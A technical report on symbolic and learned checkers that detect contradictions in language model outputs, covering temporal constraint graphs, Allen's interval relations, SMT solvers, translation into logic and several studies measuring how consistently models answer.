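# Symbolic and learned verifiers for detecting inconsistencies in language model outputs

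## Finding conflicting event orderings by algorithm: what theory guarantees

Language models sometimes contradict themselves, for example by giving an order of events that no timeline could satisfy. A set of statements is inconsistent, or contradictory, if the statements cannot all be true together. Programs can look for contradictions in two ways. Symbolic methods apply explicit rules or logic to the statements, and learned methods use a trained model to judge the text.

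Suppose a language model's answer about a company merger contains three statements about time:

- The audit ended before the merger announcement.
- The chief executive resigned after the announcement.
- The resignation came before the audit ended.

The three statements can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each earlier event to the later one. If E is the end of the audit, M the announcement and R the resignation, the arrows are E → M, M → R and R → E. Following them from E leads through M and R and back to E, so the audit would have to end before it ended, and the three statements cannot all be true.

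Any two of the three statements can be true together. Without R → E, the order E, M, R works. Without M → R, the order R, E, M works, and without E → M, the order M, R, E does. So a verifier (any procedure that takes a model's output and returns a verdict on it) will pass this answer if it compares statements two at a time. Judging each pair better would not help, because every pair really is compatible. Checking three at a time is not enough either, because a ring of four events is contradictory only when all four statements are included, and a ring of ten only when all ten are. Any smaller selection from a ring has a consistent timeline, so the verifier has to check the whole set of statements together.

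### The test for a set of orderings

A short graph algorithm does this:

1. Make one point for each event.
2. Where two events happened at the same time, merge their points.
3. For each "X before Y", draw a strict arrow from X to Y. For each "X no later than Y", draw a weak arrow.
4. Look for a cycle that includes at least one strict arrow. If there is one, the statements contradict one another. If there is none, they are consistent.

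A cycle made only of weak arrows is consistent. If X is no later than Y and Y is no later than X, the two events happen at the same time.

The test never errs in either direction. If a cycle contains a strict arrow, chaining its statements yields "X happened before X", which no timeline satisfies. If no cycle contains a strict arrow, we can build a timeline that satisfies every statement. We first merge the events on each all-weak cycle, since they must coincide, and this leaves no cycles. At least one remaining event then has no arrow pointing into it. Otherwise we could walk backwards along the arrows forever, and with finitely many events the walk would have to revisit one, which would form a cycle. We place that event next in the timeline, delete it and its arrows, and repeat until no events remain.

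In one pass over the graph, a standard search groups all the points that can reach one another along arrows. A strict arrow between two points in the same group is a contradiction, and so is a statement that X and Y happened at different times if both are in one group. The running time grows in proportion to the number of events plus the number of statements.

The program returns a cycle listing the conflicting statements if it finds a contradiction, and a timeline if the set is consistent. A person can check either one without trusting the program.

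### Durations and dates

Answers often contain amounts of time as well as orderings. Take three events with these constraints: B happened at least 10 days after A, C at most 3 days before B, and C at most 5 days after A. Let each letter stand for the day of its event, and write each statement as an upper limit on a difference:

- A − B ≤ −10
- B − C ≤ 3
- C − A ≤ 5

Adding the three lines cancels every letter on the left and leaves −2 on the right, so the statements together imply 0 ≤ −2. C falls within five days of A and B within three days of C, so B is at most eight days after A, but the statements require at least ten. Again, any two of the statements are compatible. If the last limit were 7 days instead of 5, the sum would be 0 ≤ 0 and a timeline would exist, with A on day 0, C on day 7 and B on day 10.

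Statements of this form are called difference constraints, and they can also be represented as a graph. Each constraint Y − X ≤ c becomes an arrow from X to Y with weight c. In the example, the arrows from A to C (weight 5), from C to B (weight 3) and from B back to A (weight −10) form a cycle with total weight −2. In *Temporal constraint networks*, Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) state the general theorem, which they credit to earlier work, that a set of difference constraints is consistent exactly when its graph has no cycle of negative total weight.

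The addition above proves one direction. Summing the constraints around a negative cycle always leaves zero on the left and a negative number on the right, so the constraints cannot all hold. For the other direction, suppose there is no negative cycle. Then every point has a well-defined shortest distance from a fixed starting point, and these distances can serve as the event times. The shortest route to Y is never longer than the shortest route to X plus the arrow from X to Y. This inequality is the constraint from X to Y, rearranged, so the distances satisfy every constraint.

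The Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm runs the test in time proportional to n³ for n events. It computes the shortest distance between every pair of points, and a point with a negative distance to itself lies on a negative cycle. These distances also give the earliest and latest possible time of each event. The same method also handles calendar dates. Dechter and colleagues add a point for the start of the calendar, and "on 12 March" becomes a distance from that point.

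The ordering test in the merger example is a special case in which every weight is zero. "E before M" is then E − M < 0, and the inequalities around a cycle with at least one strict inequality add up to 0 < 0, which is impossible.

### Events with a beginning and an end

Because an audit takes months, "before the audit" and "before the audit ended" are different claims. In *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, Allen (1983) developed a vocabulary for events that have duration, so that a program could reason about stories and plans in which most of the information is relative and few events have dates. Exactly 13 relations are possible between two such events: six relations, their six converses, and equality, which is its own converse. In the table, X⁻ is the start of X and X⁺ is its end.

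| Relation | Converse | Meaning | Condition on the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X before Y | Y after X | X is over, with a gap, when Y starts | X⁺ < Y⁻ |
| X meets Y | Y met by X | X ends exactly when Y starts | X⁺ = Y⁻ |
| X overlaps Y | Y overlapped by X | X starts first and ends partway through Y | X⁻ < Y⁻ < X⁺ < Y⁺ |
| X starts Y | Y started by X | they start together and X ends first | X⁻ = Y⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺ |
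| X during Y | Y contains X | X lies strictly inside Y | Y⁻ < X⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺ |
| X finishes Y | Y finished by X | they end together and X starts later | X⁺ = Y⁺ and Y⁻ < X⁻ |
| X equals Y | Y equals X | they start and end together | X⁻ = Y⁻ and X⁺ = Y⁺ |

Each condition in the right-hand column is a list of "before" and "same time" facts about points, joined by "and". Two intervals stand in the relation if and only if their end points satisfy the list, so a checker can work with points instead of intervals without changing the meaning. A program can therefore replace n events with 2n points, draw a strict arrow from each event's start to its end, add the arrows and merge the points as the stated relations require, and run the cycle test. Pairs without a stated relation add no arrows. As long as each stated pair has one definite relation, the test finds a conflict exactly when there is one.

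Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this test on language models' outputs and on their own annotations. They had written 360 English narratives and labelled every pair of events in each with one of the 13 relations. The test found contradictions in 32 of the 360 human-made networks, with 640 faulty triples, all of the form A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. For such a triple, the algorithm merges the end of A with the start of B, the end of B with the start of C, and the end of A with the start of C. All four points become one, so the strict arrow from the start of B to the end of B runs from that point to itself, and B would have to take no time at all. The annotators had treated "meets" as transitive, like "before". Even a careful reader can easily miss this error, since the median narrative has 17 events and 136 pairs,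 and the largest has 78 events and 3,003 pairs.

Allen disliked time points and treated intervals as basic. If a light comes on at an instant, then at that instant it is either both on and off or neither, depending on whether the two intervals include their ends. This matters little for a checker, since time points can reproduce all 13 relations. It does point to a problem with "meets", because a text seldom makes clear whether one event ended exactly when the next began or a little earlier. Sakhawat and colleagues regard "meets" as the least reliable label in their data.

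### Where "or" makes the problem hard

Prose often doesn't specify which of the 13 relations holds between two events. Allen therefore allowed each pair of events to have a set of possible relations, one of which holds. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, such sets. His algorithm stores a set for every pair and repeatedly shrinks it using a table of compositions. For example, if X is during Y and Y is before Z, then X is before Z. If X overlaps Y and Y overlaps Z, then X is before, meets or overlaps Z. Each new conclusion about a pair removes some relations from its set, and an empty set means the orderings contradict each other.

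Vilain, Kautz and van Beek put the running time of this procedure at n³ in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning*. Allen pointed out in the original paper that it misses some contradictions, because it guarantees only that every three intervals fit together. He gave a network of four intervals in which any three fit but all four do not. An everyday version of an example from Dechter and colleagues has four meetings, each said to have taken place on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, with no two on the same day. Any three of the meetings have a valid schedule but all four do not, so checking three at a time misses the contradiction, just as checking pairs can miss a contradiction among three. The procedure never draws an invalid conclusion, so any contradiction it reports is real. Its limits therefore lower only the recall of a checker that uses it, meaning the share of real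 contradictions that the checker flags.

An algorithm that is both fast and complete almost certainly doesn't exist, because Vilain and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of Allen statements with "or" is consistent is NP-hard. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and one exists only if P = NP, which few researchers believe. The proof, due to Henry Kautz, translates 3-SAT problems into statements about time intervals. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not-R", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that every clause holds. Kautz sets up one interval called "middle" and gives P and not-P an interval each. Statements with "or" force the two onto opposite sides of the middle, and whichever comes after it counts as true. Each clause gets three slots for its terms, placed so that at most two can lie before the middle. At least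 one term must therefore come after it and be true. A consistent timeline exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast consistency test for timelines would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

Many uses of "or" are still harmless. Vilain and colleagues describe a man who starts his newspaper before his coffee and finishes it before his last sip, but nobody noticed whether he was still reading when he started the coffee. In Allen's terms, the newspaper is before, meets or overlaps the coffee. Comparing start and end points removes the "or", because the program leaves out the arrow for the one unknown comparison. "Before or after" is different. Either the first event ends before the second starts, or the second ends before the first starts, and no set of arrows can express that choice.

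In *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*, Nebel and Bürckert used a computer to work through a couple of thousand cases and identified the largest class of relations that includes all 13 definite ones and still has a polynomial-time test. This class contains about 10 percent of the 8,192 sets. Allen's fast procedure misses no contradiction in this class, but adding any relation from outside it makes the problem NP-complete (unless P = NP, no polynomial-time test exists).

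Arrows cannot express "before or during". The phrase allows X to finish before Y starts or to lie inside Y, but not to straddle the start of Y, and arrows cannot rule out straddling unless one of the two allowed cases is chosen first. A checker that accepts the 13 definite relations and this one extra phrase faces an NP-complete problem. Some uses of the phrase are simpler, depending on how the text is read. Because a resignation is instantaneous or nearly so, "the chief executive resigned before or during the audit" means little more than that the resignation preceded the audit's end, which a single arrow can express.

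Dechter and colleagues show that reasoning about durations is NP-hard even when each constraint has at most two options. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a paragraph of prose is rarely the worst case. They also give a puzzle of realistic size. John goes to work by car in 30 to 40 minutes or by bus in at least 60. Fred goes by car in 20 to 30 minutes or in a carpool in 40 to 50. Today John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. The task is to determine whether the story is consistent and whether John could have taken the bus while Fred used the carpool.

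Each "or" has two options, which makes four cases, and each case is an ordinary set of difference constraints. With bus and carpool, John arrives no earlier than 8:10. But Fred left home no later than 7:30, so John must have arrived by 7:50. The graph therefore has a negative cycle of −20 minutes, and the case fails. The other three cases are possible, so the story is consistent. Twenty such choices would make about a million cases. To avoid checking them all, a program can fix one option at a time, test for a negative cycle after each, and backtrack as soon as one appears, which rules out every case that shares the faulty combination. This usually saves a great deal of computation, though in the worst case it saves none.

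### Totals, quotas and exclusive roles

A modern solver works in much the same way but can also handle claims that aren't about time. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values that make it true. Such formulas can express many rules about roles. For example, "Osei chaired the committee", "Lindqvist chaired the committee" and "the committee had only one chair" can be written as three formulas over two variables, and no assignment of values makes all three true.

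An SMT solver, usually Z3, extends this to formulas that contain numbers and order relations. One part of the solver chooses a side for each "or", as a SAT solver would, and another part checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints can all hold together. If they can't, for example because they contain a negative cycle, the solver records the conflicting constraints and never tries that combination again.

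Suppose the merger answer also describes a review committee:

- The committee had seven members.
- Every member was either an executive or an independent director, and nobody was both.
- Three members were executives.
- Independent directors held at least two thirds of the seats.

Let n be the number of members, x the executives and i the independent directors. The statements become n = 7, n = x + i, x = 3 and 3i ≥ 2n. The first three equations give i = 4, so the quota becomes 12 ≥ 14, which is false. The conflict depends on all four statements. If a member could be both an executive and an independent director, the committee could have five independent directors and meet the quota. Without the fixed total, it could have nine members, six of them independent.

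Rules about roles that change hands also involve time. "The company never had two chief executives at once" means that, for any two holders of the post, A and B, either A left by the time B took over or B left by the time A took over. No set of arrows can express this "before or after" condition, which is why an SMT solver is used here instead of a plain cycle test. If the answer gives one person's term as 2019 to 2022 and has a successor take office in 2021, the solver tries both orders and finds that both fail.

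A verdict of "contradictory" is not much use for correcting an answer that contains forty statements. A solver can narrow the search by returning an unsat core, a subset of the formulas that already contradict one another. The programmer attaches a label to each commitment, meaning a statement that the answer binds the model to, written in a form a program can compare with others. The solver then looks for a solution in which every label is true. If it proves that there is none, it reports which labels the proof used. In the committee example, the core would be the four statements above. The idea is about as old as Allen's algebra. His 1983 paper mentions a version of his system by Marc Vilain that used more memory but could identify the facts behind an inconsistency. In a cycle test, the cycle is itself the core, so no extra step is needed to find it.

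A core may contain statements that the conflict does not need, although a program can trim it by removing one statement at a time and testing again. When an answer contains separate conflicts, such as the audit cycle and the committee error, the solver may well report only one until someone repairs it and runs the check again. A core also does not identify which statement is false. Any one of the three merger statements could be false, and dropping any of them restores consistency. To choose between them, a program needs a further rule, such as removing the fewest statements overall, or more evidence.

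Solvers can also fail to give an answer. For true-or-false variables and linear arithmetic, meaning sums and comparisons without products of unknowns, a complete solver will always find an answer given enough time. If formulas multiply unknown whole numbers together or make general claims about unlimited collections, no algorithm can decide every case, and the solver may return "unknown" or run out of time. A checker that counts "unknown" as "consistent" loses its guarantee because it may accept a contradiction.

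### From the formulas back to the text

The theorems guarantee that if the cycle test or a correct solver reports a contradiction, no timeline or assignment of values satisfies the encoded statements, and that if it reports consistency, at least one does. A person or program must first turn ordinary language into commitments or logical formulas, a step that researchers call autoformalization and this report calls translation. The theorems don't guarantee that the translation matches the text.

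A verdict of "contradictory" requires less of the translation than a verdict of "consistent". A reported contradiction is real if each formula in the conflict follows from the sentence it translates. The translation may skip half the answer, because adding statements never removes a contradiction. A program that translates only ten of an answer's forty statements and finds a cycle among them has found a real fault, provided it translated those ten correctly. To show that the whole answer is consistent, the formulas would have to capture everything it asserts, along with any relevant background knowledge. In practice they hardly ever do, and the verdict then means only that the checker found no conflict in the part it could translate. The checker also returns "consistent" when it can't extract any statements from the answer.

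Translation mistakes can create a false contradiction or hide a real one. Suppose the merger answer mentions an internal audit that ended in March and an external one that ended in June. If the translation uses the symbol E for both, a cycle may appear even though the text is consistent. Or the answer may describe one event as the audit's end in one place and as the auditors finishing their work in another. If the translation gives these two symbols, the cycle breaks and the solver misses a real contradiction. The solver cannot detect either mistake because nothing in a formula fixes what its symbols mean, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. A solver would treat a formula in exactly the same way if its predicate "Cube" meant being a room. Brunello and colleagues argue that one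 can judge a translation only against a stated vocabulary with its intended meanings, and that much of the literature leaves these meanings implicit.

The choice of vocabulary also limits which contradictions a checker can find. Brunello and colleagues use the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translation that treats "passed some exam" as a single property is faithful to that sentence, but it can't represent which exam was passed or with what grade, so a checker using it would miss a later conflict over grades. A checker can also miss contradictions because it lacks background rules. "A is a cube" and "A is a tetrahedron" are consistent formulas until somebody adds the rule that nothing is both. People supply such rules without thinking, but a symbolic verifier, whose verdicts come only from explicit rules, code or a logic solver, has only the rules its programmer wrote down.

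A consistent ordering can also be wrong. An answer that puts the resignation, the audit and the announcement in the wrong order will pass if it keeps to that order throughout. Sakhawat and colleagues asked models to state the relation between every pair of events in a narrative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the most consistent model in their comparison, produced 242 networks with a relation for every pair. Of these, 87.6 percent had a valid timeline, close to the 91.1 percent of the human annotations. The model still disagreed with those annotations on 24.7 percent of the relations it gave. The cycle test found inconsistencies in the annotators' networks too, so some of these disagreements will be the annotators' errors, but probably not all of them.

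## Tests of symbolic checkers on model answers: what they catch and how much they can read

A symbolic checker can translate answers most easily when the questioner fixes their form. If a model may answer only "yes" or "no", a program can turn each answer into a commitment by looking it up in a table. Such a checker has nearly full coverage, meaning that it can read and check almost every answer, but its verdicts apply only to the questions somebody chose to ask. Coverage becomes a problem when answers are longer and their form is less restricted.

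### The same question asked both ways

The simplest test is to ask a model a question twice, changing one word. The model reads a text and answers "Was the audit before the merger talks?" and, separately, "Was the audit after the merger talks?" Two "yes" answers contradict each other. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made 224 such pairs from an existing set of questions and counted a pair as inconsistent when the model gave the same answer to both. GPT-4 did so on 31.25 percent of pairs when it saw only the text and the question, and on 27.23 percent when the prompt also included worked examples. The changed word made almost no difference to the answers of some weaker models of that time. LLaMA-2-7B, without examples, gave the same answer twice in 99.85 percent of cases.

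Converting GPT-4's percentages back into counts gives an idea of how many errors the test finds. Without examples, GPT-4 answered both questions correctly in 144 pairs and gave the same answer twice in 70. In the other 10, it changed its answer, as it should, but was wrong both times. The test therefore found 70 of the 80 pairs with at least one error, without using the correct answers.

The rule assumes that the two events can't overlap. Two "yes" answers always conflict, but two "no" answers can both be correct if the events overlap, and an audit may well be running during merger talks. Qiu and colleagues ruled out overlap when they built the pairs by giving the two questions opposite correct answers. A checker for arbitrary text would have to accept two "no" answers unless it knew that one event ended before the other began.

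Two years later, Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on the same pairs and reported 20.1 percent inconsistency with ordinary prompting. The figure fell to 8.0 percent when the model first wrote and answered the reversed question, then reconsidered the original with both in view. They describe their measure as counting any pair with at least one wrong answer, which is broader than counting pairs where the model gives the same answer twice, so the 20.1 percent may not be strictly comparable with the 2023 figures. They also tried applying the rule mechanically with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, by having it answer the reversed question and inverting the result. This did worse than letting the model weigh the two answers, because a mistake on the reversed question carries over to the original.

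*Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing "before" to "after" can still lead models to inconsistent answers, and traces the behaviour to a small number of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. The closest evidence on current rates comes from an October 2026 study of 360 narratives by Sakhawat and colleagues. They asked for the relation between every two events in both directions, so that "A before B" in one place requires "B after A" in another. The rates at which models broke this rule varied very widely, even among models released at about the same time. Of the pairs each model answered both ways, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the rule in 0.3 percent, GPT-6-Luna in 6.4 percent, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite in 21.3 percent and Qwen3.7-Flash in 37.6 percent. These rates don't continue the older series because the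 task is different. With 13 relations there are more ways to fail than with "yes" and "no", but the model writes both directions in one output and can look back at what it wrote.

Some tests with "consistency" in their name do not measure whether a model contradicts itself. *Beyond Timestamps* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs an open question with a claim about the same fact. For example, a model might be asked how many electric vehicles a company had launched before a certain one, and then asked to judge a claim about the company's total. The paper's "consistency rate" is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. If a model gives a wrong number and then endorses a claim with the same wrong number, it has not contradicted itself, but the pair does not count toward the rate. The measure helps find answers that rest on guesswork, but it requires knowing the correct answers,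 which a contradiction test does not.

### Forecasts that a bettor could exploit

A checker can read probabilities as easily as "yes" and "no", and probabilities must satisfy more rules. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and, asked separately, gives 0.55 to the event not happening. The two should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.15. If the model had to trade at these prices, a bettor could sell it a contract paying $1 on each outcome, collect $1.15, and pay out $1 either way.

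Forecasts vary a little from one run to the next, so a checker needs to know how large a violation is, and it needs a scale that works for different rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the bettor's guaranteed profit as the scale. They treat each forecast as a price from a logarithmic market maker, an automatic trader that pays ln(b/a) to anyone who moves the price of an outcome from a to b if that outcome then occurs. In the example, the bettor moves the event's price to p and the price of its negation to 1 − p:

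- If the event happens, the profit is ln(p/0.60) + ln(p/0.45).
- If it doesn't, the profit is ln((1 − p)/0.40) + ln((1 − p)/0.55).

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.526, where the profit is about 0.023. Paleka and colleagues flag a set of forecasts when the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more, which is roughly what a forecaster loses by giving 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its negation. Because of the logarithm, the same error yields a larger profit when forecasts are near 0 or 1. For example, the sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.10, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057, more than five times as much.

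They apply ten rules in this way. For example, two wordings of one question should get the same probability. If one event implies another, it can't be the more probable of the two. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. On questions scraped from prediction markets, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the threshold on 58 percent of negation checks and 56 percent of rewordings, but on only 27 percent of implication checks. Part of this difference arises because the negation and rewording rules require an equality, while the implication rule requires only an inequality, which a careless forecaster will often satisfy by luck.

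The checker can read numerical answers without translating them, but the generated questions can introduce errors. GPT-4o wrote the negated and combined questions from the originals, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical form. If a badly written negation passes that filter, the checker will report a violation where the forecaster made no mistake.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but this varied by rule and question set. The researchers correlated each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. There were few forecasters, and the researchers note that better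 models tend to do better on both measures anyway. They also built a forecaster that enforces consistency by collecting GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions, finding the prices at which the bettor's profit is greatest, and returning those prices. It became more consistent on the rules it enforced, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A forecaster that answered 50 percent to every question would pass the negation and rewording checks perfectly.

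### Running a solver after every answer

Checks on two or three forecasts can't find a conflict that depends on five answers. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave this job to a solver. They wrote 390 case files, each a list of facts and rules about something like a meeting schedule, an access policy or an investigation, and added sets of about five connected questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether the case file entails a given statement, contradicts it, or leaves it unknown. Their procedure has four steps:

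1. The program starts from a version of the case file in logical form.
2. After each answer, the model writes down the commitment. "Entailed" commits it to the statement, "contradicted" to the statement's negation, and "unknown" to nothing.
3. A solver tests whether the case file and all the commitments so far can be true together.
4. If they can't, the solver returns an unsat core and the model gets to see the conflict. It may change the answer, weaken the commitment or withdraw an earlier one, and the program accepts the repair only if the set becomes satisfiable, meaning that all its formulas can be true together. After two failed attempts, the program drops the commitment and sets the answer to "unknown".

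In one example, a model says that two meetings may overlap and later says that overlapping meetings never exceed the room's capacity, although these two together would. The solver finds the conflict, and the repair changes the first answer.

With this procedure, the share of question sets that DeepSeek-R1 answered consistently rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Four other models started between 0.46 and 0.55 and ended between 0.88 and 0.92. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step raised its share only to 0.60. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question raised it to 0.63, even though voting improved the accuracy of single answers from 0.80 to 0.86. Voting is a common remedy for unreliable answers, but it settles each question separately and so does not make the winning answers consistent with each other. It also took 2.75 times the original running time, compared with 1.55 times for the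 solver with repairs.

The jump to 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same kind of solver check, run on the same extracted commitments, both guides the repair and produces the score. A procedure that drops whatever it can't reconcile should score close to 1 by construction. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from cases left unrepaired, since the program stops when a repair would withdraw more than three earlier commitments. If the extraction step misreads an answer, the same error affects both the repair and the score. Salla and colleagues do not report that anyone read the repaired answers to check whether they agreed with one another in plain language.

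The score also doesn't separate answers that contradict each other from answers that contradict the case file. The solver tests the answers together with the file, so one answer that contradicts the file makes the whole set inconsistent, even if the model's answers agree with each other. Some of the "cross-query contradictions" may therefore be mistakes about a single question.

Accuracy is a more independent measure, because human annotators labelled the correct answers. With the repairs, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85, about one more correct answer for every four sets of questions. Step-by-step reasoning alone reached 0.84. The repairs therefore did not reduce accuracy, but they mainly improved agreement among the answers.

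A model can become more consistent by answering "unknown" more often. The paper denies that this happened. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" 18 percent of the time before checking and 19 percent with a simpler version of the procedure, which changes the offending answer to "unknown" instead of repairing it. These figures are hard to reconcile with the share of consistent sets, which rose from 0.62 to 0.92 in the same comparison. Making a set consistent this way requires changing at least one answer to "unknown". With about five answers per set, that should raise the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points, unless other answers changed from "unknown" to something else. Similarly, Qwen2.5-72B's consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.88 while its share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17 percent. The comparison also gives DeepSeek-R1 an initial consistency of 0.62 and accuracy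 of 0.68, while the main results give 0.56 and 0.80, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The audit of the extraction step has a similar problem. According to the text, two annotators examined 100 cases, 25 from each of four domains, and found 8 failures. The accompanying table reports 12 failures in 160 cases, 40 per domain. The two versions can't both describe the sample, but the rough accuracy is believable because both put it at 92 or 93 percent. The paper also says that every extraction failure led to a harmless "unknown". That is plausible when the solver can't parse the model's output, but much less plausible when an extracted commitment left something out or had the wrong polarity, because a solver accepts any well-formed formula, even one that misrepresents the answer.

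Even if the 93 percent figure is accurate, it was measured on an easy task. The case file was already in logical form, the model chose among three labels, and extraction covered only the key statement behind the label.

### A whole timeline in one answer

Sakhawat and colleagues asked for a much larger answer in a fixed format. Each model received a narrative, a numbered list of its events and definitions of Allen's 13 relations, and had to write a table with one row and one column per event. Each pair of events appears twice, once in each direction, so the longest story needs 6,006 entries. The researchers fixed the prompt, the parser and seven hypotheses before querying any model.

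Their parser accepts a row only if the row has the right number of symbols, because otherwise it can't tell which symbol belongs to which event. The first column of figures below gives the share of event pairs that the parser could read, and the last gives agreement with the human annotations on those pairs. The cycle test checks whether a timeline is valid, and was run on networks in which the parser could read every pair.

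| Model | Pairs read | Conflicts between the two directions | Complete networks with a valid timeline | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.0% | 0.3% | 212 of 242 | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1% | 6.4% | 138 of 222 | 72.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 21.3% | 68 of 207 | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.5% | 37.6% | 19 of 114 | 58.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.4% | 90.1% | 1 of 4 | 4.9% |

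Most of the unread pairs were lost because the models miscounted the symbols in a row. Of the rows DeepSeek wrote, 18.3 percent had the wrong length, and more than three quarters of those were off by a single symbol. Most of the loss was in long stories. With 8 to 15 events, the parser could read at least 96.8 percent of the pairs from each of DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. With more than 40 events, it could read 33.6, 9.9 and 31.0 percent, respectively. This is a problem for a contradiction checker because long stories offer the most opportunities for conflict, and the counts of valid timelines in the table come mainly from shorter ones.

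A more lenient parser recovered much of the loss without new model calls. If a row has one extra symbol, the entry for the tenth event is either the tenth or the eleventh symbol, depending on where the extra one was inserted. When those two symbols are the same, the entry is certain. The recovery parser accepts such entries and fills some of the remaining gaps from the same pair's entry in the opposite direction. Coverage rose from 60.0 to 83.6 percent for DeepSeek and from 48.1 to 87.0 percent for GPT-6-Luna, and DeepSeek's recovered entries were about as accurate as the rest. But entries filled from the opposite direction automatically agree with their source, so they can't be used to test whether the two directions conflict.

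So even with a fixed format, coverage depended heavily on how strict the parser was, and so did the models' scores. A program that always answers "before" would be right on 60.7 percent of pairs. With unread pairs counted as wrong, DeepSeek scored 45.2 percent under the strict parser and only matched that program under the forgiving one.

Consistency was a poor guide to correctness. DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna differ by only 2.5 points in agreement with the annotators, but 88 percent of DeepSeek's complete networks have a valid timeline, compared with 62 percent of GPT-6-Luna's. Gemini was more consistent than Qwen but agreed with the annotators slightly less, although each model's score covers a different selection of pairs.

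The researchers also tested whether removing the contradictions makes the answers better. For each output, they used a solver to find a complete and consistent network that kept as many of the model's entries as possible. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 5.8 to 13.9 points. Nearly all of this gain came from filling in missing entries, and writing "before" in every gap worked better than the solver (70.2 percent against 59.1 for DeepSeek). On the entries the models had supplied, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points, though the solver was set to change as little as possible and so could hardly have changed it by much. When the solver replaced a model's entry, it turned a wrong one into a right one only 22 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the model. A solver has no evidence about which statement in a cycle is false.

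The models' errors are also hard to detect with a consistency test because they tend to agree with each other. In the annotations, about 89 percent of relations follow from two others. A solver can detect an error when a model gets two such premises right but gives the wrong conclusion, but models rarely made this kind of mistake. It accounted for at most 4.4 percent of the errors on events two or more sentences apart, whereas 66 to 78 percent of correct entries had a suitable pair of correct premises. Errors cluster around events that the model misread. A model that places a flashback in the wrong month will tend to place it wrongly relative to everything else in that month, and the resulting timeline can be consistent but wrong. Flashbacks were the hard case for the two strongest models. On before-and-after pairs, DeepSeek's accuracy was about 91 percent or higher in most arrangements,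 but 74 percent when both the story and the event list mentioned the later event first.

In the 32 human-made networks that fail the cycle test, the models repeated the annotators' impossible "A meets C" at most 8.6 percent of the time. They gave the logically required "A before C" in 8 to 26 percent of cases, but this was scored as wrong. Leaving out the 32 stories raised the models' scores slightly and did not change their ranking. Anyone who grades models against human labels of this kind can first run the test on the labels with almost no effort.

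### Free prose

Most answers that people want to check are ordinary paragraphs, so a program, today usually a language model, has to find the statements and translate them into logic. In their survey of translation into first-order logic (the standard logic of "every" and "some"), Brunello and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. The translator first chooses a vocabulary, a list of the things and relations that the formulas will mention, and then writes each sentence in that vocabulary. The survey concludes that the best reasoning models do the second task well when given the vocabulary. It found no direct measurements of the first task and hardly any methods that address it separately. The first task matters a lot for detecting contradictions because the vocabulary determines whether two sentences are about the same event.

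Three kinds of error contribute most to a contradiction checker's wrong results. One is confusing distinct entities, as when the same symbol stands for both the internal and the external audit.

Another translation error is lost scope, where the translator misjudges how much of a sentence a word like "every", "if" or "said" applies to. "Every director missed a meeting" may mean that each director missed at least one meeting, not necessarily the same one, or that all of them missed the same meeting. If the answer adds that no meeting had more than one absentee, this is compatible with the first meaning but, with several directors, contradicts the second. Choosing the wrong meaning therefore makes the checker report a false contradiction or miss a real one. The same error occurs with reported speech. "The chief executive says the audit ended in March, but the auditors say June" consistently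 describes a disagreement, but a translation that drops "says" and "say" gives the audit two end dates.

Unstated assumptions can also lead to false reports of contradiction. If an answer lists both Osei and Lindqvist as chair of a committee, and a background rule allows only one chair, the statements conflict only if the two served at the same time. When the answer leaves out the timing and the translator writes formulas without dates, the solver reports a conflict that isn't in the answer.

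It is hard to say how often these errors occur. Some researchers report that models translate well and others that they translate poorly, which Brunello and colleagues attribute to differences in what the models were asked to do. Two correct translations of a sentence may use different symbols, and there is no reliable way to match them. Many researchers therefore grade translations indirectly, by checking whether a solver reaches the right verdict from them, but wrong formulas can also lead to the right verdict. For example, reversing every "before" in a translation would neither create nor remove a cycle of arrows, so a cycle test would still give the right verdict even though every formula was wrong.

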